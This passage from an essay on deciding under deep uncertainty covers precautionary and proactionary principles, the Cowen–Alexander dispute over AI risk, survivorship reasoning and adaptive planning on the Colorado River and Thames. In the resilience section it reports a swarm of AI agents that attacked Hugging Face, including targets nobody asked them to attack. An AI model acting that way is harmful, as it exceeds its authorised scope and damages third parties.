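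This removes one excuse for doing nothing but leaves open what governments should do. A similar rule in a French law of 1995 requires the measures to be proportionate and their cost economically acceptable. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Dupuy and Grinbaum (2005) object that nobody can say what is proportionate to a harm of unknown size.

Stronger versions of the argument demand action or shift the burden of proof. In the Wingspread Statement of 1998, scientists, lawyers and environmental activists said that people should take precautions even before science has fully established cause and effect, and that anyone proposing an activity should have to show that it is safe. An open letter of March 2023 called on developers to pause training the most powerful AI systems for at least six months, so that they could agree on protocols to make these systems "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The Oman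 Observer's *The right way to regulate AI* describes the letter as an application of the precautionary principle.

The philosopher Stephen Gardiner tried in 2006 to identify when a strong version is reasonable. He started from conditions that John Rawls had given for using maximin, which judges each option by its worst outcome, and added the fourth condition below:

1. People have no reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
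2. They care little about gains beyond what the cautious option guarantees.
3. The other options could lead to outcomes they can't accept.
4. Those outcomes are realistic possibilities.
5. When all of this is true, people should choose by the worst outcome.

With these conditions, maximin no longer recommends caution in every case. In the government's earlier choice between releasing a technology at once, in stages or not at all, maximin favoured holding back because the worst payoff was −20, compared with −40 for a staged release. But a staged release could bring a gain of 60, which the government presumably cares about, and a loss of 40 may be acceptable. Gardiner's conditions would then give the government no reason to use maximin. They might give it one if −40 stood for the collapse of society and −20 for a recession. The conditions are hard to apply, though, because people who argue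 over a technology often disagree about whether an outcome is realistic or a gain is worth having.

### Does precaution forbid everything?

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that strong versions of the precautionary principle are paralysing, because they forbid inaction as well as action. A government that bans nuclear power to prevent accidents may cause more people to burn coal, which pollutes the air and warms the climate. Since either choice could lead to catastrophe, the principle would forbid both nuclear power and the ban. Sunstein thinks people miss this contradiction because they look at some risks and ignore others. He accepts a narrower principle for catastrophes, which also considers the costs and dangers of preventing them.

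Daniel Steel, a philosopher of science, defended the precautionary principle in a 2015 book. He argues that people can avoid paralysis if they specify how severe a harm must be, how much evidence there must be for it and what precaution should follow. They must then apply the same standard to the precaution itself. If the standard forbids the precaution it recommends, they need to change one or the other. Among the precautions that pass this test, they should, in his view, prefer those that cost less.

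If a precautionary rule counts any catastrophe that anyone can imagine, it will forbid both nuclear power and a ban on it. If the rule counts only catastrophes with a scientifically plausible mechanism, it may permit at least one of these options. If it still forbids both, planners can look for another measure, such as stricter reactor safety rules together with limits on coal.

Steel's reply rebuts the charge that precaution is always self-defeating. But the precautionary principle still needs an alternative that passes its own test, and people can get different answers by requiring more or less evidence. Those who want to press ahead with a technology often deny that holding back is a safe alternative.

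### When knowledge lags behind power

The philosopher Hans Jonas thought that ordinary ways of weighing risks did not suit modern technology. As Dupuy and Grinbaum explain, he held that our power to cause enormous harm gives us a duty to foresee what our choices will do. When the stakes are so high, he considered it irresponsible to just weigh a catastrophe by its probability, like any other outcome. He thought people should focus on the worst case and make sure that it never happens.

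Jean-Pierre Dupuy and Alexei Grinbaum accept much of this but argue that people can have a duty to do only what they are able to do, and that the consequences of technologies that set off complex processes are impossible to foresee. More research may not help, because it sometimes reveals complications that leave people less certain. They also think people may know that a catastrophe is coming and still not believe it, so governments have tended to wait until after a disaster to act.

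Dupuy and Grinbaum's remedy is to keep in view a picture of the future that is terrible enough to repel people and credible enough to make them act. They argue that people should treat the catastrophe as if it were inevitable and keep revising the picture as the technology and society change. Their example is London's police commissioner, who said in 2004 that some terrorist attack would inevitably get through, but that his job was to make sure it didn't.

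The advice contains a contradiction, which Dupuy and Grinbaum acknowledge. If people prevent the catastrophe, it was not inevitable. They try to resolve this by giving the catastrophe a tiny but non-zero weight, which they say is not a probability. This may be a good way to keep safety engineers alert, but a government can't use it to decide how much to spend or which of several possible catastrophes to concentrate on.

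It can also be hard to describe the worst case. Admiral William Leahy, a senior adviser to the American president, had taught physics and chemistry, yet he said as an expert in explosives that the atomic bomb would never go off. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, uses Leahy's mistake to show how implausible a new danger can look before people understand the science behind it. Without that science, it is hard to believe that two pieces of metal, each small enough for one person to carry, could destroy a city.

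Nielsen gives three reasons why it is especially hard to make a detailed case that superintelligent AI could destroy humanity. If people can already describe a route to disaster, finding it doesn't require superhuman intelligence. A convincing warning may lead people to prevent the disaster. And anyone who can think of a workable method has good reason not to publish it.

A real danger might lack a detailed scenario, but a harmless technology would lack one too, so the missing scenario is weak evidence either way. When Leo Szilard and Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons, they could name the material and explain the chain reaction, so other physicists could check the claim. A government that hears only that something terrible might happen has to decide how cautious to be without knowing which precautions would work.

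## The argument that uncertainty is a reason to go ahead

Some people conclude from the same uncertainty that society should go ahead. Tyler Cowen argued this about AI in March 2023 in *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history*, an essay on his blog Marginal Revolution. Within days Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, criticized the argument as a fallacy.

### Cowen's argument

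The essay is informal, but its reasoning is roughly this:

1. Nobody foresaw the longer-term effects of fire, printing or fossil fuels, and nobody can foresee those of AI.
2. Every specific scenario for AI is therefore improbable, including the ones in which it kills everyone.
3. People who argue about a scenario for a long time come to think they can predict it. They also become more pessimistic, because destruction is easier to describe than a society that holds together.
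4. The world can't stay as it is, whatever people decide about AI.
5. AI offers immense benefits, and waiting could let China take the lead.
6. So "we should take the plunge".

Cowen does not want developers to ignore the danger. He supports constructive work on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend, and has funded some of it through his grant programme, Emergent Ventures.

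His claim about history is most convincing for social effects. Daily Nous' *Thinking about Life with AI* illustrates this with a 1950 *Popular Mechanics* article about life in the year 2000. Its author anticipated video calls and wider use of plastics, but assumed that "the housewife of 2000" would do the cleaning. A reader replied that even the technical predictions were ridiculous, since the plastics were dishes that would melt in hot water and go down the drain.

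Cowen is probably also right that long argument can mislead people. Before the American presidential election of 1976, the psychologist John Carroll asked people to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Each group then thought the victory it had imagined was more likely than the other group did. Someone who spends years describing how AI will cure diseases may become overconfident in the same way, so Carroll's result applies to optimists as much as to pessimists. Destruction is also not always easier to describe, and Nielsen argued that a real danger from superintelligence might be very hard to set out in detail.

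### The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy

In Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander reduces Cowen's reasoning to the claim that because nobody can predict anything about the situation, it will be fine. He looks for stronger versions of the argument and rejects the three he finds.

One version of the argument appeals to base rates, meaning how often similar things have happened before. Hardly anything has ever threatened to wipe out humanity, the argument goes, so people should assume that AI won't either unless they have strong evidence. Alexander asks what base rate would apply if astronomers saw a 100-mile-long alien starship approaching the Earth. For AI, an optimist could point to a hundred major inventions since agriculture, none of which killed everyone, and conclude that the risk is near 0%. A pessimist could point to about a dozen occasions when a more intelligent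 human species replaced an earlier one, and conclude that it is near 100%. The pessimist's history is doubtful, because some of these species coexisted for very long periods, but Alexander's point is only that anyone who uses a base rate has to defend the comparison behind it.

Another version of the argument treats every possible outcome as equally likely, so if extinction is one of 100 outcomes, its probability is 1%. But anyone can make the danger look as small as they like by listing more harmless outcomes. For example, they could add that the aliens might be missionaries, scientists or traders in search of uranium.

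The last version puts the burden of proof on people who worry. Alexander compares it with some doctors' claim, early in the Covid-19 pandemic, that there was no evidence the virus could spread between people. Nobody had yet studied the question, so there was no evidence that it couldn't spread either.

Alexander put the chance that AI would cause human extinction at 33%. He complained that Cowen's phrase "a distant possibility" might mean 33%, 5% or 1%, and that Cowen had avoided choosing a number.

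Alexander's summary is a little unfair, because Cowen never wrote that everything would be fine. Cowen expected great upheavals and a large absolute amount of harm. But he also argued that the risk of extinction shouldn't impress us because each scenario is improbable, and Alexander is right to criticize that argument.

### Many paths, one ending

Suppose analysts could list 200 detailed futures for AI, each with a probability of 0.5%. If 60 of them end in catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe is 30%, and if only two do, it is 1%. Analysts can't work out which total is right from the fact that each future is unlikely. Similarly, Stockfish is likely to win a game of chess even though any particular sequence of winning moves is improbable.

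This applies equally to good endings, so it doesn't show that AI is dangerous, but it does mean that anyone drawing a practical conclusion needs some view about what share of the paths end badly. Cowen writes that the good from radical technological change "will considerably outweigh the bad", which is a forecast and not agnosticism. He also claims that AI will probably overturn most people's lives as unpredictably as fire or printing did, which Daily Nous calls a bold prediction in itself.

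Cowen could reply that he is agnostic about details and is only generalising from earlier technologies, most of which did more good than harm. That would be consistent, but his argument would then depend on the historical record, not ignorance. He would have to explain why printing is a better comparison than, say, nuclear weapons.

Alexander also wrongly says that people who are totally uncertain about a statement should give it a probability of 50%. Suppose someone knows nothing about the starship and considers three statements: it will attack, it will trade, or it will fly past. At most one can be true, but at 50% each their probabilities add up to 150%. Giving "attack" a probability of 50% also means treating "attack" and "no attack" as two equally likely scenarios, although Alexander has just rejected counting scenarios. The rule does little harm in his own example, "are bloxors greeblic?",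 because nobody knows what the words mean, but people know what extinction means and know something about AI.

Alexander's 33% doesn't depend on this rule, since he says it came from thinking about AI for a long time. He gave part of a more specific case in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (October 2026), where he argues that each generation of models has been more intelligent than earlier ones and that AI will at some point exceed human intelligence. The psychologist Steven Pinker had objected that intelligence is not a single quantity, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander would need further steps to get from greater intelligence to extinction, but he and Pinker are at least arguing about how AI works.

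People can also worry about a risk without putting a number on it. Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Pointers From Gary Marcus* dismisses insiders' probabilities of extinction as "spitballing", on the grounds that nobody has a framework for assigning them. But it doesn't laugh off the recent warnings from people inside AI companies.

### Cowen's forecasts since 2023

Cowen has continued to make definite predictions. At a conference in New York, he said that AI "will not bring mass unemployment" but will change most jobs, according to Fortune (2026). In a keynote described in New Savanna's *AI won't unfold in society as fast as the Silicon Valley pundits* (2026), he expected AI to raise economic growth only from about 2% to about 2.5% because of human bottlenecks. In 2023 he had said that people can predict the short term, though imperfectly. A lasting change in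 a country's growth rate looks more like the medium-term outcomes that he said nobody was good at predicting.

He has also challenged people who fear AI to bet on their beliefs. In Marginal Revolution's *Mistakes in financial economics* (2026), he tells them to spend $5,000 or $10,000 a year on put options, which pay out if share prices fall below a set level. He suggests that few do because, deep down, they sense that AI "really won't be that bad after all".

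The journalist Tom Chivers, whom Cowen quotes, had already given one reason not to bet against shares. He thinks AI will most likely boost the economy enormously, with a small but serious chance that it kills everyone. Betting against shares would lose money in the first case and be pointless in the second. Yglesias (2026), in *The economy could survive a downtick in A.I*, adds that people worried about AI safety have mostly given him optimistic investment advice, such as buying shares in the chipmaker Nvidia.

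Cowen replies that many disasters would have a frightening middle stage in which people could cash in their options. If so, a worrier who expects a slow and visible disaster has some reason to buy them. Suppose she thinks there is a 5% chance over ten years of a crash that leaves her time to spend the winnings. If she spends $10,000 a year on options, they would have to pay $2 million in that case to break even on average, though she might accept less for the sake of insurance. Someone who expects a sudden disaster has much less reason to buy. Even if worriers did turn out to be insincere, that would be hardly any evidence about AI.

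### If the world can't stand still

Alexander's reply to the 2023 essay leaves out the claim that matters most for a decision, which is that nobody has the option of staying where they are. Cowen makes this claim in answer to an imagined critic who asks whether he would board a plane without knowing if it could land safely. He says Americans have lived for decades with their country's dominance and without radical technological change, and that both conditions are ending. If people must face upheaval anyway, he thinks they should at least get something for it.

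The earlier choice between releasing a technology at once, in stages or not at all shows how much this can matter. Holding back was worth −20 in the bad future, but suppose it were worth −120 because another country releases the technology first. The worst outcomes are now −200 for immediate release, −40 for a staged release and −120 for holding back, so a government using maximin would switch from holding back to a staged release. A government using any other sensible rule would also reject holding back, because a staged release is now better in both futures.

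But immediate release still has a higher expected payoff than staged release only if the chance of the good future is above 80%. To justify immediate release, Cowen would have to show that going slowly is dangerous too. Suppose a rival could overtake the country during a staged release, lowering the payoff of staged release in the bad future from −40 to −160. Immediate release would then have the higher expected payoff whenever the good future was more likely than not. Maximin would favour immediate release only if both slower options could end worse than −200.

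Cowen argues that delay is dangerous. He wrote in 2023 that waiting would mean facing "a 'more Chinese' version of the alignment problem", and that no international cooperation was available. In *How to Lose the AI Arms Race* (2026), he warns that America's enemies won't slow down even if its government is tempted to. In *AI With a Western Soul*, a February 2026 episode of The Long Game podcast, he said that the smartest AIs were very Western and that their worldwide use was arguably the greatest soft-power victory in history. These are predictions about what governments will do and how much it matters which country leads in AI, so they need their own evidence.

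The evidence is mixed on whether AI companies could slow down despite competition. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, called for companies to improve their models more slowly, and his rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk supported him. Martin Wolf, writing in The Irish Times' *‘I told you so’ will be too late* (2026), agreed that a slowdown is rational "when risks are unknown, perhaps huge, and also hard to contain". But he expected competition between companies and between countries to be the biggest obstacles, and President Trump stressed the contest with China. Homeland Security Newswire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* describes a precedent for restraint in the 1975 Asilomar conference, which helped to keep research on new DNA technologies from outrunning knowledge of the risks. It also describes how pressure to catch up with a competitor defeated self-regulation in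 the case of the Boeing 737 Max, and people died. It argues that AI companies are more like aircraft makers than academic biologists.

"Standing still" can also mean different things. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026), from the career advice group 80,000 Hours, points out that companies could stop building more powerful models while everyone continued to use and study the present ones. Alexander's *Pause For Thought* (October 2023) describes a debate whose participants thought AI was dangerous but disagreed about what a pause would mean, whether governments could bring one about and whether it would help. They agreed more on its general form, a ban on the most advanced models that would leave smaller ones legal.

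People have some control over whether they are able to hold back. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic, says safe AI development requires three things: progress in safety, the ability to evaluate risk, and capability restraint. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) defines capability restraint as the ability to steer and restrain AI development when safety requires it. A government that lacks this ability today could try to acquire it, for example by finding ways to verify compliance with an agreement.

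Another argument for going ahead makes the opposite assumption, that people could stop AI but would struggle to restart it. In *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, a post on the forum LessWrong, wolajacy (2026) claims that progress depends on a wave of investment that would be difficult to revive. A pause would then probably turn into a long slump, and wolajacy considers never developing superintelligence worse than even a moderate existential risk. For someone who accepts this, holding back is an irreversible choice, so the value of keeping options open counts against it. But the claim about investment is also a prediction, and investors returned to both railways and the internet after losing confidence in them.

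### Resilience instead of anticipation

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky made a more general case for accepting uncertainty in his book *Searching for Safety* (1988). He distinguished anticipation (predicting and preventing dangers) from resilience (the capacity to cope with dangers after they appear and to learn from them). He objected to a policy of "trial without error", under which nobody may try anything until someone has shown it is safe, because people discover many dangers, and many ways to make life safer, only by trying things.

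Wildavsky's argument is about how to spend limited resources. Suppose a country faces 20 possible disasters, one of which will happen, and each would do 100 units of damage. With the same money, it can either prevent one of them completely or build hospitals and reserves that reduce the damage from any of them by 20%. If all 20 are equally likely, prevention saves 5 units on average, while the hospitals and reserves save 20. If experts can show that one of the disasters has a 50% chance of happening, preventing it saves 50 units on average. Prevention therefore saves more only when someone can identify a disaster with a probability above 20%. Wildavsky favoured anticipation where people could predict a danger well and knew what to do about it, and resilience where they could not.

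He also thought richer societies are generally safer because they have more resources to deal with the unexpected. A restriction that makes a country poorer can therefore cause deaths even if it prevents the accident it was meant to prevent.

Resilience, like learning from use, helps little if nothing is left that can recover. In the example, reserves that cut flood damage by a fifth might not help at all in a disaster that destroyed the reserves too.

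Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, applied the idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI's effects on society to unfold over decades, because organisations will take a long time to change how they work. They recommend that governments collect reports of AI incidents, protect whistleblowers, strengthen defences against cyberattacks and other known threats, and help defenders use AI. Many of these measures would be useful whichever forecast turned out to be right.

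They oppose policies that restrict advanced AI to a few organisations, arguing that a single failure or theft could then affect everyone, and that fewer people could study the models or build defences with them. Supporters of restriction answer that a model which helps defenders may help attackers more, especially in biology, where developing a vaccine takes far longer than releasing a virus.

The main disagreement is about speed. Amodei says AI has been advancing drastically faster since roughly the summer of 2026, mostly because AI increasingly helps build its own successors. If he is right, institutions may have much less time to learn than Narayanan and Kapoor expect. His other main concern, a cyberattack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on the company Hugging Face, supports both sides. People survived this visible failure and could learn from it, as Wildavsky would have wanted. But the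 agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack, and a more capable swarm might leave less opportunity to respond.

### The cost of forgone benefits

In 2004 the philosopher Max More proposed a proactionary principle as a rival to the precautionary one. It puts a high value on people's freedom to innovate and asks anyone who wants to restrict a technology to do several things:

- judge its risks and opportunities by the available science instead of popular fears;
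- count the costs of the restriction, including the benefits that people would lose;
- choose measures in proportion to how likely and how serious the harm is.

Few defenders of moderate precaution would object to this list. But More puts the burden of proof on people who propose restrictions, while the Wingspread Statement put it on people who propose the activity. When neither side can prove its case, the side with the burden loses, so each principle settles the hardest cases before anyone examines them. More's rule could allow a catastrophe because nobody had yet proven how it would happen, just as a strict precautionary rule might forbid every option.

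Nuclear power is the usual example of benefits lost to excessive caution. The climate scientists Pushker Kharecha and James Hansen estimated in 2013 that nuclear plants had prevented about 1.84 million deaths from air pollution since 1971, mainly because fossil fuels would otherwise have supplied the power. After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany began closing its reactors early. In 2019 the economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha estimated that the closures were causing about 1,100 extra deaths a year through air pollution. For comparison, estimates of eventual deaths from the Chernobyl accident range from about 4,000 among the most exposed people to tens of thousands across Europe.

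Such figures depend on what would have replaced the reactors. Germany burned more coal than it would have with its reactors running, but it could have closed coal plants first, and the deaths are partly a result of that choice. It's also uncertain how much of the industry's decline was due to caution. American utilities cancelled reactors in the 1970s and 1980s partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than expected and interest rates were high. Construction costs also rose in France, where the state strongly supported the programme.

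A count of deaths so far also leaves out rare disasters that haven't happened, such as a nuclear war made more likely by the spread of reactor technology. Andrew Leigh, an economist and Australian government minister, said in a speech published by the Australian Treasury (2026) that the tools of economics suit marginal changes and risks that people can price. He said economists are less comfortable with unlikely, enormous events whose probabilities are themselves uncertain. The German figures are therefore good evidence that caution can kill people, but much weaker evidence about how to treat a technology whose main danger is a single catastrophe.

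### What survivors can learn from history

Cowen says that anyone redoing world history would accept the printing press "in a heartbeat", even though it contributed to the Wars of Religion. But people alive today benefit from printing and didn't live through those wars, so they might judge it differently from a German villager of 1630. Fire and printing are also favourable examples. A list of past technologies could include asbestos insulation and leaded petrol, which many countries adopted widely and later banned.

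The record is even weaker evidence about extinction. *Red teaming existential risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that forecasts of the threat from technology should start from the base rate of human extinction, which is zero, but admits that this is only mild comfort. Even taken at face value, a record of a hundred harmless inventions would not show that the risk is zero. If each invention had a 3% chance of killing everyone, humanity would still have about a 5% chance of surviving all hundred, so we couldn't confidently rule out a risk of nearly 3% from the next one.

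The record would also look the same to survivors whether or not the inventions had been dangerous. Suppose ten inventions each had a 10% chance of ending humanity. People would survive all ten in about 35% of possible histories. Historians in those worlds would find ten inventions and no extinctions, just as they would if the inventions had been harmless. Tegmark and Bostrom found this flaw in the safety argument for particle colliders.

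Philosophers disagree about whether people can count their own survival as evidence that an invention was harmless. Harmless inventions always leave survivors, while the dangerous ones in this example do so only 35% of the time, so survival seems to favour the harmless explanation by nearly three to one. But nobody would have been alive to observe the other result.

This problem is mostly absent for smaller disasters, because people survive to record them. If new technologies often came close to destroying humanity, some would probably have killed a tenth or a half of it, but none has done so in a single disaster. This is evidence that past technologies were not extremely dangerous, though it is weaker evidence about a technology that differs from them in an important way.

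Near misses are also evidence, and they are less comforting. On 26 September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, decided that it was a false alarm and told his superiors so. Because no war followed, a table of how past technologies turned out would leave this incident out.

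## Planning methods that do not need a single forecast

Officials who disagree about whether uncertainty calls for caution may still be able to agree on a plan. Planners usually settle on a forecast before looking for the best action, so a dispute about the forecast can delay the rest of the planning. Marchau and colleagues describe methods that start with a proposed plan instead. Planners look for conditions in which it would fail, then change it or prepare to change it later. They need some idea of the range of possible futures, but they don't have to agree on which one will happen.

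### Assumption-based planning

The simplest of these methods needs no computer. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed assumption-based planning to help the US Army adjust its plans after the Cold War. It works as follows:

1. Planners list everything the written plan assumes, including what nobody thought to write down.
2. They mark the "load-bearing" assumptions, which would make the plan fail if they were false.
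3. They pick out the load-bearing assumptions that could fail during the life of the plan.
4. For each of these, they choose a signpost, meaning an event or trend that would show the assumption starting to fail.
5. They add shaping actions, which make the assumption less likely to fail, and hedging actions, which prepare for its failure.

The Channel Tunnel's backers could have used this method, but someone would first have had to notice that most of their forecasts assumed expensive flights. A budget airline's first flight from London to Paris would then have been a useful signpost. As a shaping action, the backers could have signed long contracts with train companies, and as a hedge they could have borrowed on terms that allowed for fewer passengers.

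### Robust decision making

After Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in April 1982 and Britain sent a fleet to retake them, people at RAND who distrusted computer simulations of combat challenged the modellers to predict how the war would go. The modellers declined, saying that their models provided insight rather than predictions. The sceptics wondered what that insight was worth if nobody could trust the predictions.

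Robust decision making came out of debates like this one. Its answer is that an unreliable model can still help people compare plans. British commanders could have run the same simulation thousands of times, with different assumptions about Argentine missiles, to see which mix of ships coped with most of them. The method has five steps, which planners often repeat:

1. **Frame the choice.** The people involved set out their goals, the available actions, the uncertainties and a model that connects them.
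2. **Simulate.** Analysts run each candidate strategy through many futures, each with a different combination of assumptions.
3. **Find the failures.** A computer program looks for a simple description of the futures in which a strategy misses its goals.
4. **Compare the trade-offs.** Planners see what each strategy costs and where it does better or worse than the others.
5. **Revise.** They design new strategies to deal with the failures, often with triggers for later action, and test those too.

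The third step requires a compromise between simplicity and accuracy. Suppose a strategy fails in 300 of 1,000 futures. The program finds that demand grows by more than 3% a year in 250 futures, and that the strategy fails in 225 of these. The description "demand grows by more than 3% a year" covers three-quarters of the failures, and the strategy fails in 90% of the futures that fit it. Adding conditions might make the description more accurate, but it would also be harder to remember and might miss more failures.

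### The Colorado River

In 1922 the states along the Colorado River divided its water using what amounted to a point forecast, an average flow of about 18 million acre-feet (maf) a year. (One maf is about 1.2 cubic kilometres.) They gave 7.5 maf a year each to an upper and a lower group of states. From 2000 to 2024 the flow averaged only 12.9 maf a year, according to the Interior Department's *Reclamation Publishes Final Environmental Impact Statement for Future Colorado River Operations* (2026).

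In 2010 the seven Colorado River states and the Bureau of Reclamation, the federal agency that runs the main dams, began a study of the next fifty years. RAND researchers helped them use robust decision making. As Marchau and colleagues describe, the analysis concentrated on two goals. An average of at least 7.5 million acre-feet a year should flow from the upper states to the lower ones over any ten years, and the surface of Lake Mead, the reservoir behind the Hoover Dam, should stay at least 1,000 feet above sea level.

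The analysts combined six scenarios for water demand, two for how managers would run the reservoirs, and nearly 2,000 sequences of river flow, which made 23,508 futures. Some of the flow sequences came from the measured record, and others came from climate models or reconstructions of earlier climates.

Under the existing rules, Lake Mead was in danger of falling too low if the Colorado River averaged less than 15 million acre-feet a year over the whole period and less than 13 million over its driest eight years. The historical record includes such low flows. In the climate models' projections, all at least 2°F warmer than the past, such low flows could occur even with slightly more rain and snow.

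The planners then drew up packages of projects to save or supply water, and added triggers for starting them. Every year in the simulations, a manager checks the river's flow over the past five years and the levels of Lake Mead and Lake Powell, the large reservoir upstream. If these fall below set values, the manager starts the next project on a list that puts the cheapest water first, so more projects are started in drier futures. *New Colorado River Basin Study Examines Tremendous Challenges of the Coming 50* (Groves, Fischbach and Bloom, 2012) names saving water in cities, saving it on farms and desalinating groundwater among the options that consistently helped.

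Evan Bloom, one of the RAND researchers, later tested how early the triggers should start new projects:

| Strategy | Share of futures in which it missed its goals |
|---|---|
| Keep the existing rules | 54% |
| Start projects at the original study's triggers | 48% |
| Start them somewhat earlier | 35% |
| Start them much earlier | 19% |
| Start them at the earliest triggers tested | 16% |
| Carry out every project regardless of conditions | 11% |

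Earlier triggers prevent more shortages, but managers may end up paying for unnecessary projects. Carrying out every project wastes the most money if the river stays high, and still fails in about one future in nine. Bloom concluded that if the chance of a severe decline in the river was about 30% or more, the listed projects would probably not be enough. The states would then need larger changes, such as new water markets or prices.

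He also worked out when planners should change the plan. If the river continued roughly as it was, with severe droughts, they should add or save 2.1 million acre-feet a year by 2030. If the evidence by then pointed to a severe decline, they should raise that to more than 3.6 million in the following decade.

The river has since become much drier. The Colorado River Research Group's *Colorado River Insights, 2026* (2026) puts its natural flow over the last seven years at 10.3 maf a year. In January 2026 the Bureau of Reclamation used similar methods to compare five options for managing the reservoirs after the current rules expire, running each option through 1,200 futures (*DMDU Overview and Approach*, 2026). Under one option, Lake Powell was likely to fall below 3,500 feet, 10 feet above the minimum for generating power, if the river averaged less than 11.9 maf a year over any ten years.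 It averaged 11.8 maf a year from 2012 to 2021, so people can see that the option is risky even if they disagree about the climate.

The states failed to agree on a plan. In August 2026 the Interior Department adopted its own, which sets outer limits until 2036 and allows officials to write new rules within them about every two years. For 2027 and 2028 it reduced the lower states' allowance by 1.25 million acre-feet a year. Nevada sued within days, according to the National Law Review's *Interior’s Post-2026 Colorado River Operating Framework Draws Immediate Legal Challenge* (2026). In Bloom's simulations, a manager could start the next project as soon as a trigger was reached, without first getting seven states to agree.

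### Adaptive pathways on the Thames

Some projects take so long to build that planners must decide on them decades before they are needed. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues developed dynamic adaptive policy pathways in the Netherlands, a method for this problem in which planners map out sequences of options. For each option, planners work out the conditions in which it would stop meeting its goals, which options could follow it, and how early they would have to start on the next one.

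London's flood defences are an example of this approach. The Thames Barrier, a row of movable gates across the river, has protected the city from high tides since 1982. In 2012 the Environment Agency, which manages the barrier, published Thames Estuary 2100, a plan for the rest of the century. The planners prepared for a sea-level rise of about 0.9 metres by 2100 but made sure they could adapt the defences to an extreme rise of 2.7 metres. They intended to maintain the existing defences first, then raise them, and later choose between improving the barrier and building a new one.

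A simplified version with invented numbers shows how to find the trigger for each step. Suppose the existing defences work until the sea has risen 0.4 metres, and higher walls would work until it has risen 1 metre. The walls take 15 years to build and a new barrier takes 30. To finish in time, the city must start each project before the sea reaches the old defences' limit, and the faster the sea is rising, the earlier it must start:

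| Project | Start if the sea is rising 8 mm a year | Start if it is rising 15 mm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Higher walls | At a rise of 0.28 m, after 35 years | At a rise of 0.18 m, after about 12 years |
| New barrier | At a rise of 0.76 m, after 95 years | At a rise of 0.55 m, after about 37 years |

The city has to measure the sea level and its rate of rise and keep a site free for the barrier, but it doesn't have to know today whether it will need the barrier in 67 years or 125. A sudden acceleration could still leave too little time, so a cautious city would start earlier than the table shows.

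A trigger can also give a false alarm. The Thames plan tracks ten indicators, including how often the barrier closes, because frequent closures leave less time for maintenance. The barrier's operators aim for no more than about 50 closures a year. It closed 50 times in the winter of 2013–14, mostly because heavy rain had swollen the river, but far fewer times in the following winters. If they had treated one bad winter as a trigger for building a new barrier, they might have spent billions of pounds decades too early. But waiting for several bad winters in a row would use up some of the time needed for construction.

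In 2023 the Environment Agency changed the plan in response to new information, moving the deadline for raising the defences upstream of the barrier from 2065 to 2050. The Dutch Delta Programme, which protects the Netherlands from floods and water shortages, also reviews its main decisions every six years.

### The Collingridge dilemma

Adaptive plans work only if people learn what they need to know while they can still act on it. In his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*, David Collingridge argued that this is often impossible with new technologies. Early on, people can change a technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they find out, companies, workers and customers depend on it and resist change. Such resistance can be strong even without a new technology. Cities and farms grew up around the shares of the Colorado River's water that the states agreed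 on in 1922, and a century later those shares are still hard to change, even though people understand the river better.

Parson (2016), in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, argues that the dilemma is real but that societies have often managed it. He describes three situations in which they have done so:

- **The technology is new but the way it does harm is familiar.** A new kind of engine may still emit gases that scientists already understand, so regulators can predict much of the damage.
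- **People can build in precautions without knowing exactly what will go wrong.** Nuclear plants and airlines have backup systems and trained operators, and relatively few organisations run them.
- **The danger comes from research itself.** Governments pay for much of this work and can stop it, as the United States did with some experiments on making dangerous flu viruses more transmissible.

Parson admits that some of these successes, such as the safe running of particle colliders, may have been luck.

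The dilemma is hardest to escape when a technology does harm in a way nobody has seen before. For example, whole industries already used CFCs by the time chemists warned about them. The dilemma is also serious when the harm depends on how people behave, as with drivers who use smartphones, or when a name such as "synthetic biology" covers many different activities. Parson puts artificial intelligence in this last group.

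He suggests that regulators should take more speculative risks seriously and ask how people might want to use a new capability. They should also be willing to impose controls earlier, and to tighten or loosen them as they learn more. He would give technical agencies more power to make these changes, though he accepts that this raises questions about democratic accountability. His example is cheap gene-editing kits, which sold for about $200 when he wrote. Once thousands of hobbyists own such kits, governments cannot easily control what each of them does, so they have to either act earlier or hope that no one causes harm.

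Early controls can become entrenched too. Companies that have paid to comply with a rule may want to keep it because it makes it harder for new competitors to enter the market, and officials may be reluctant to give up their powers. An expiry date can help because the rule then lapses unless somebody makes the case for renewing it.

Collingridge recommended choosing technologies that people can correct cheaply. A country that builds many small power plants can stop early if the first few disappoint, whereas one that spends fifteen years building a giant plant learns little until it has spent most of the money. This advice is less useful if the large plant would be much cheaper to run, or if the technology is software that anyone can copy. Another approach is to agree on which events will trigger a change of plan before anyone knows who will lose from it, although the losers may still try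 to change the agreement when one of those events occurs.

### Choosing futures and hidden probabilities

Critics object that planners who claim to do without probabilities still assign them implicitly when they choose which futures to simulate. In its 2026 analysis, the Bureau of Reclamation measured robustness as the percentage of futures in which an option met a goal. This measure weights every future equally, so its results can change with the list of futures, as they can under the equal-weights rule.

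Suppose strategy A succeeds in every wet future but only a quarter of the dry ones, while strategy B succeeds in three-quarters of each. If analysts simulate 600 wet futures and 400 dry ones, A succeeds in 70% of the total and B in 75%. If they simulate 800 wet futures and 200 dry ones, A succeeds in 85% and B still in 75%.

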